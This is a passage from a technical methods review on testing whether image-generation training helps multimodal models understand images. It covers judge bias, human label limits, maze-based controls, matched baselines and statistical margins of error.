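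*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges, measures self-preference in a way that would also work for pictures. It calculates how much more a judge prefers a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for unrelated judges. RealUnify's scores allow a rough version of this calculation. Gemini scored pictures from Nano Banana, a related model, 3.7 points higher than people did, while Qwen2.5-VL, which is unrelated, scored them 11.4 points higher. This gives no sign that Gemini favoured Nano Banana, but a single lenient judge is a poor basis for comparison. Gemini's excess over human scores was slightly larger for Nano Banana than for the direct pictures of the three open models, where it was between 1.2 and 2.6 points.

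In UEval, GPT-5-Thinking gave its own responses a lower average score than the other five judges did, contrary to the expected pattern of models favoring their own output. It may be a strict judge in general, so we would need its scores for other models' responses to know whether it was more lenient with its own.

Family bias distorts an inference gain least, because both scores belong to the same model and the bias may largely cancel. The risk is greater for a system gain. If a Gemini judge compares a unified Gemini model with a pipeline from other companies, any favouritism helps only the Gemini model. Adding a second judge from another developer is a simple precaution. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which trains image models to improve on their own output, scores one of its tests separately with a Qwen and an InternVL judge.

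### The limits of human labels

Researchers measure model judges against people, but people don't always agree. The three people in the GenEval study answered a yes/no question about short prompts and had written guidance for awkward cases, but they still disagreed on 14.9% of the pictures. People would probably disagree more about whether a drawing guide progresses logically. Shi and colleagues report only the average of their four experts' scores, so we can't tell whether the experts differed by less than the two or three points that OneCAT and OmniGen2 gained.

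Human labels are expensive, so researchers use few of them. For GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues had one person label each picture instead of three, after a pilot in which all three people agreed on 91% of 200 pictures. They collected labels for half of the prompts, or about 400 pictures per model. With that many pictures, a score of 31% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, even if every label is correct.

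Some uncertainty in the scores comes from the image model rather than the grader, because the same prompt produces a different picture each time. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates that with one picture per prompt, the geometric-mean score has a standard error of about 1.3 points for one image model and 2.4 for another. Averaging four pictures per prompt roughly halves the standard error, but it also quadruples the number of pictures to score, which is much more expensive with human graders than with a model judge.

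## What a sound test of transfer would need

Mazes are a convenient example for working out what a test of transfer needs. A program can draw as many as researchers want and check every answer, which avoids most of the trouble with human labels and model judges. Suppose a model sees a picture of a maze and writes the moves from the start to the exit. The program follows the moves and marks the maze as solved if they form a shortest route. The score is the percentage of mazes solved.

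### What the score should show

Construct validity is how well a score supports the claim people base on it. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed it did. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

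Bean and colleagues recommend measuring only the intended ability. A model can fail a maze because it misreads a wall, plans badly, or writes its moves in a form the program can't read. Training on generation might affect any of these, so a change in score could reflect a change in formatting rather than understanding. They advise testing such side skills separately. For the maze, researchers could ask each model whether a wall separates two given cells, and have it copy out a list of moves in the required format.

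The choice of task also limits what a test can show. A gain on mazes would show that learning to generate images can help a model solve mazes. It would be poor evidence about visual understanding in general, since Ge and colleagues found that such training helps only some capabilities.

### Crossing training with drawing

The maze test varies whether the model learned to generate images and whether it answers with the help of an intermediate picture. Only three of the four combinations are possible, because a model that never learned to generate images can't draw its own picture.

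Researchers could train three copies of one starting model: one on understanding, one on generation, and one on both. The generation-only copy would then draw for the other two. It would always be told to redraw the maze with a numbered grid over it, and the answering model would see both the original maze and the redrawn one. The scores below are invented.

| Answering copy | No picture | Picture from the generation-only copy | Own picture |
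|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding only | 40 | 45 | Impossible |
| Understanding and generation | 43 | 49 | 47 |

Three of the gains come straight from the table.

| Gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Training gain in understanding | 43 − 40 | +3 |
| Inference gain of the joint copy | 47 − 43 | +4 |
| System gain over the two separate copies | 47 − 45 | +2 |

The middle column helps explain the system gain. Given the same pictures, the joint copy scores 4 points higher than the understanding-only copy (49 − 45). But it scores 2 points lower with its own pictures than with those of the generation-only copy (47 − 49). The joint copy therefore beats the pipeline because it answers better, even though its pictures are less useful.

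The table also shows whether joint training makes a model better at using pictures. Pictures from the generation-only copy raise the joint copy's score by 6 points and the understanding-only copy's by 5, so the joint copy gains 1 point more.

If no generation-only copy exists, any outside image generator can supply the pictures. The two answering copies can still be compared fairly because both receive the same pictures, but the system gain is no longer a matched comparison. RealUnify's two procedures correspond roughly to the first and last cells of the bottom row, and the stand-in base models in UniG2U-Bench approximate the top left cell.

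Researchers would have to calculate agreement differently, by having the joint copy both draw and write the route, then comparing the two answers maze by maze.

### Controls for the picture

The joint copy's 4-point inference gain could have several causes besides the grid it drew. Changing only the picture can separate the grid's effect from the others. The scores are again invented.

| Picture | Joint copy's score | What the control tests |
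|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | – |
| Its own grid | 47 | – |
| Blank image | 44 | Whether the extra step helps by itself |
| Second copy of the original maze | 44 | Whether a second look is enough |
| Grid drawn for a different maze | 36 | Whether the answer depends on the picture's content |
| Grid from the generation-only copy | 49 | Whether the picture has to be the model's own |
| Correct grid drawn by a program | 60 | How much better drawing could add |

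The blank image accounts for 1 of the 4 points, perhaps because the longer procedure makes the model work more carefully. A second copy of the maze does no better than the blank image, so seeing the maze twice doesn't explain the gain. The remaining 3 points seem to come from the grid.

Giving the model the grid for a different maze lowers its score to 36, so the model uses what the picture shows. This control can't show that correct pictures help, because a wrong picture can mislead a model that gains nothing from a correct one. The result with the other model's grid rules out that the benefit depends on private information passing between the joint copy's two abilities.

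A correct picture must not contain the answer. The correct maze pictures in Uni-MMMU show the route, whereas a numbered grid leaves the model to find it.

### What studies with altered pictures have found

In *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran most of these controls on mazes, using a picture with an added grid and coordinates. The table shows the percentage of easy mazes that two vision-language models solved.

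| Picture | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None (reasoning in words) | 25.0 | 70.0 |
| Random noise | 8.3 | 60.0 |
| Image from a different maze | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Drawn by Qwen-Image-Edit | 26.6 | 58.3 |
| Drawn by Nano Banana 2 | 45.0 | 83.3 |
| Correct grid | 90.0 | 100.0 |

Good grids helped both models greatly, although neither had drawn them. For Qwen3.6-Plus, an image from the wrong maze hurt performance far more than noise did, presumably because noise is easier to ignore. However, the easy set appears to contain only 20 mazes, so Qwen3.5-9B's 20-point gain from Nano Banana 2's drawings amounts to about four mazes.

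Unified models gained less from correct grids. BAGEL solved 5% of the easy mazes by reasoning in words, none with its own grid and 15% with a correct one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that weak understanding, more than weak drawing, limits unified models. That doesn't fit LongCat-Next, another unified model, which solved 20% with its own grids and 60% with correct ones. A test needs mazes that the models solve some of the time. On medium and hard mazes, most unified models scored zero under every condition, so those mazes couldn't reveal a gain.

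The same study found a leak in a procedure from earlier benchmarks, in which the model draws the puzzle after every move. The procedure stopped after the number of moves in the shortest solution, which revealed how long the answer should be. On a puzzle about moving parked cars, the unified model Show-o2 scored 56.6% with this hint and 0% without it. The maze gains in UniG2U-Bench may be partly due to the same leak.

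Drawing first usually requires the model to plan a picture, and the planning can help or harm by itself. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the planning from that of the picture on V\*, a test of finding small objects in large photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B first wrote a hint describing a helpful picture. It then scored 60.2% with the hint alone, 58.6% with the hint and a second copy of the photograph, and 49.7% with the hint and a picture generated from the hint. The generated picture corrected eight wrong answers but made 28 correct answers wrong. The loss therefore came from the picture itself, not from the planning or the presence of a second image.

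On 43 questions where the hint asked for a close-up, replacing the generated picture with a real crop of the photograph raised the score from 51.2% to 72.1%. The plan to use a close-up was often good, but the generator lost the detail that the question asked about.

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also included a condition in which the model planned its drawing but never saw the result. In the other conditions, a separate program did the drawing, sometimes with deliberate errors. All four models answered the same 1,200 questions.

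| Model | Words only | Planned, not drawn | Drawn | Drawn wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

The size of o3's gain from drawing depends on the baseline. Drawing raised its score by 3.0 points compared with planning alone, but by only 0.3 compared with reasoning in words. On geometry, GPT-5.5 scored 81% when it reasoned in words, 60% when it only planned a drawing, and 46% when it saw the drawing, so more than half of the loss occurred without any picture.

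Every model scored lower with wrong drawings than with ordinary ones, and the wrong drawings changed between 33% and 54% of the answers. Yan and colleagues use this to distinguish whether a model depends on drawings from whether the drawings help it. GPT-5.5 depended on the drawings to some extent but did better without them.

Some models barely use the images they request. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied models that zoom in on parts of a photograph, which raises the same problem as generating images. They replaced each close-up with a crop from a random place in the photograph. On the V\* benchmark, DeepEyes scored 83.3% with the real crops and 83.8% with the random ones. Mini-o3's score fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, partly because it kept requesting new crops until it ran out of attempts.

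The correct option's lead over the strongest wrong one in DeepEyes's predicted probabilities grew by 0.412 after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one. So most of the increase came from requesting a crop, not from what the crop showed. Without the random crops, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the image.

The results differ by system. In *VBVR-Pro* (2026), removing the intermediate image or covering it with noise hurt performance more than disturbing the intermediate text. *How and What to Imagine?* (2026) explains that a model might not use the picture it generates because ordinary training rewards a good picture and a correct answer separately, so the picture can become a "decorative side-product". The paper proposes hiding part of the original view from the answering step during training, so that the model has to use its picture.

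### Matching the training

The joint copy sees more pictures and takes more training steps than the understanding-only copy. No single baseline removes both differences, and each of these answers its own question:

- A copy trained on the same understanding data and nothing else shows what adding generation training does, whatever the cause.
- A copy that takes as many training steps as the joint copy, with further understanding examples in place of the drawing examples, shows whether the computing was better spent on drawing.
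- A copy that describes the additional pictures in words shows whether drawing them matters. Wu and colleagues used this control for geometry.

For the maze test, the third copy should write out the position of every wall instead of an ordinary caption.

The models should also match in the number of parameters they use to answer. A joint model with separate parameters for generation has a larger total, but those parameters can go unused when it answers directly, without generating an image. If the joint model still uses more parameters to answer, the comparison needs an understanding-only version that uses the same number.

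### Matching the cost of an answer

Generating a picture also adds computation to each answer. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, one helper picture from Janus-Pro took 576 tokens, as many as several paragraphs of written reasoning would take. For diffusion models, researchers would have to compare total computation or time instead of tokens, because each denoising step processes the whole image. The FLUX generator in the same experiments ran 28 such steps per picture.

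Whether the test needs a text baseline with equal compute depends on the claim. To show that the picture carries useful information, researchers only need to compare it with a blank image of the same size. To show that drawing is a good way to solve mazes, they also need to let the model use the same amount of compute on text, for instance by listing the walls before it plans a route.

Yu and colleagues compared words and drawings on three tests, again with Qwen3-VL-8B.

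| Test | Direct answer | Reasoning in words | Drawing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQAPro (charts) | 40.8 | 56.6 | 38.7 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 61.2 | 63.7 | 57.3 |
| ERQA (reasoning for robots) | 44.3 | 36.7 | 42.8 |

On charts, a few more words helped far more than a picture did. On ERQA, the model scored 6 points higher when it drew than when it reasoned in words, but it scored higher still when it answered directly. A study that compared drawing only with written reasoning would have reported a gain from drawing, even though drawing made the model worse than answering directly.

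Researchers should also choose one drawing procedure before they see the scores. Wen and colleagues define a model's score after drawing as the higher of two results, one from a single picture and one from several rounds of drawing. Taking the higher of two noisy scores produces a small gain on average even when neither procedure helps. Several rounds also require more computation than one.

### How many mazes?

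Two conditions that use the same mazes can share most of their right and wrong answers, and only the mazes whose result changes contribute to the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. Let c be the share of items that change between right and wrong in either direction, and n the number of items. If the true difference is small, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

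margin = 1.96 × √(c / n)

If a test has 400 items and 30% of them switch between right and wrong, the 95% margin of error on the measured gain is 1.96 × √(0.30 / 400) = 0.054, or 5.4 points. A measured gain of 3 points could then reflect anything from a true loss of about 2 points to a true gain of about 8.

Planning a test requires a second formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, researchers need about this many items:

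n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × c / d²

For a difference of 2 points, this gives 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.02² = 5,880, or about 5,900 items. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many items.

The next table applies the first formula to comparisons from earlier sections. It assumes that 30% of the items changed in every test, because most papers don't report the actual share.

| Comparison | Items | Margin | Reported differences |
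|---|---|---|---|
| RealUnify, drawing before answering | 400 | ±5.4 | −9.5 to −0.2 |
| RealUnify, writing before drawing | 600 | ±4.4 | +0.2 to +15.0 |
| ROVER, drawing while reasoning | 404 | ±5.3 | +0.6 to +2.8 |
| UniG2U-Bench, drawing before answering | 3,000 | ±2.0 | −8.0 to +0.3 |
| RISEBench, one model against a pipeline | 360 | ±5.7 | +2.2 |

The largest differences in RealUnify and UniG2U-Bench are well outside the margin. Every gain in ROVER is inside it, as is the system gain on RISEBench. All five of ROVER's models improved, which is slightly better evidence than a gain in one model, but the results aren't independent because the models were tested on the same questions.

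The true margins may be narrower. In Yu and colleagues' experiment on V\*, 36 of 191 answers (19%) changed between the hint alone and the generated picture. At that rate, 400 items would give a margin of 4.3 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 3,700 items. Readers could do this calculation themselves if benchmark papers reported how many answers changed in each direction.

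Asking each question several times also helps, because some changes in score come only from randomness in the model's answers. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Related items give less information than the same number of independent items. If the test includes four rotations of every maze, a model that solves one will probably solve the others. Miller describes a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Moves within a maze are also related, so the test should count each maze, rather than each move, as an item.

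A program can easily make 6,000 mazes, which would reduce the margin to 1.4 points. The training, inference and system gains in the invented table would all exceed that. The 1-point difference in how much pictures help the two copies would still be too small, because it combines four scores and so has a margin of about 2 points if the changes in the two copies are unrelated.

Adding more mazes to the test doesn't remove the variation between training runs. If the runs of both copies vary as much as Guo and colleagues' did (a standard deviation of 0.37 points), the difference between one run of each has a margin of error of about 1 point. Measuring a training gain therefore requires several runs of each copy. An inference gain can be measured on a single run if the claim is only about that finished model.

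### Who can run which part?

Few research groups could fill the whole table for a large model, because developers rarely release versions with only one ability.

| Researchers | Training gain | Inference gain | System gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with a finished model | Only for further training, or against a stand-in | Yes, with every picture control | Only against models that happen to exist |
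| The model's developers | Yes, at full size | Yes | Yes, if they also train the separate models |
| Groups training small models | Yes, with repeated runs | Yes, but small models may draw badly | Yes, at small size |

Outsiders can do more than most benchmarks have done so far. Yu and colleagues tested 13 pairs of separate models and two unified models on ten tasks without training anything. Outsiders can also swap in blank, mismatched or correct pictures with any model that accepts a second image. If a model is open, they can continue its training, as Ge and colleagues did with BAGEL. That measures how more training in drawing affects a model that could already draw, which may differ from the effect of learning to draw in the first place.

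Only developers can measure a large model's original training gain, and the most useful comparison may require less extra training than they expect. With the amounts of data that Wu and colleagues used, training an understanding-only copy alongside a joint copy that was already planned would increase the number of training examples by about 30%. The increase in computation won't be exactly 30%, since a drawing example and a question require different amounts. Measuring the system gain also requires a generation-only copy, which would bring the total number of training examples to about twice the original.

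For the largest models, even 30% is a lot to spend on a model that the developer doesn't plan to sell. A developer that starts from a vision-language model could instead run a shorter comparison, training one branch further on understanding data alone and the other on both understanding and generation. If the developer published both versions, outsiders could run the picture controls on them.

Small-scale studies can run the full design several times, but their gains may not hold at a larger scale. Guo and colleagues' gain, for example, nearly disappeared with more data. A small study is therefore more informative if it repeats the maze test at three or four model sizes and amounts of data. If the training gain were 3 points at every size, it would be reasonable to expect some gain in a larger model. If the gain fell from 3 points to 1 as model size increased, that would suggest a large model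 might gain nothing.
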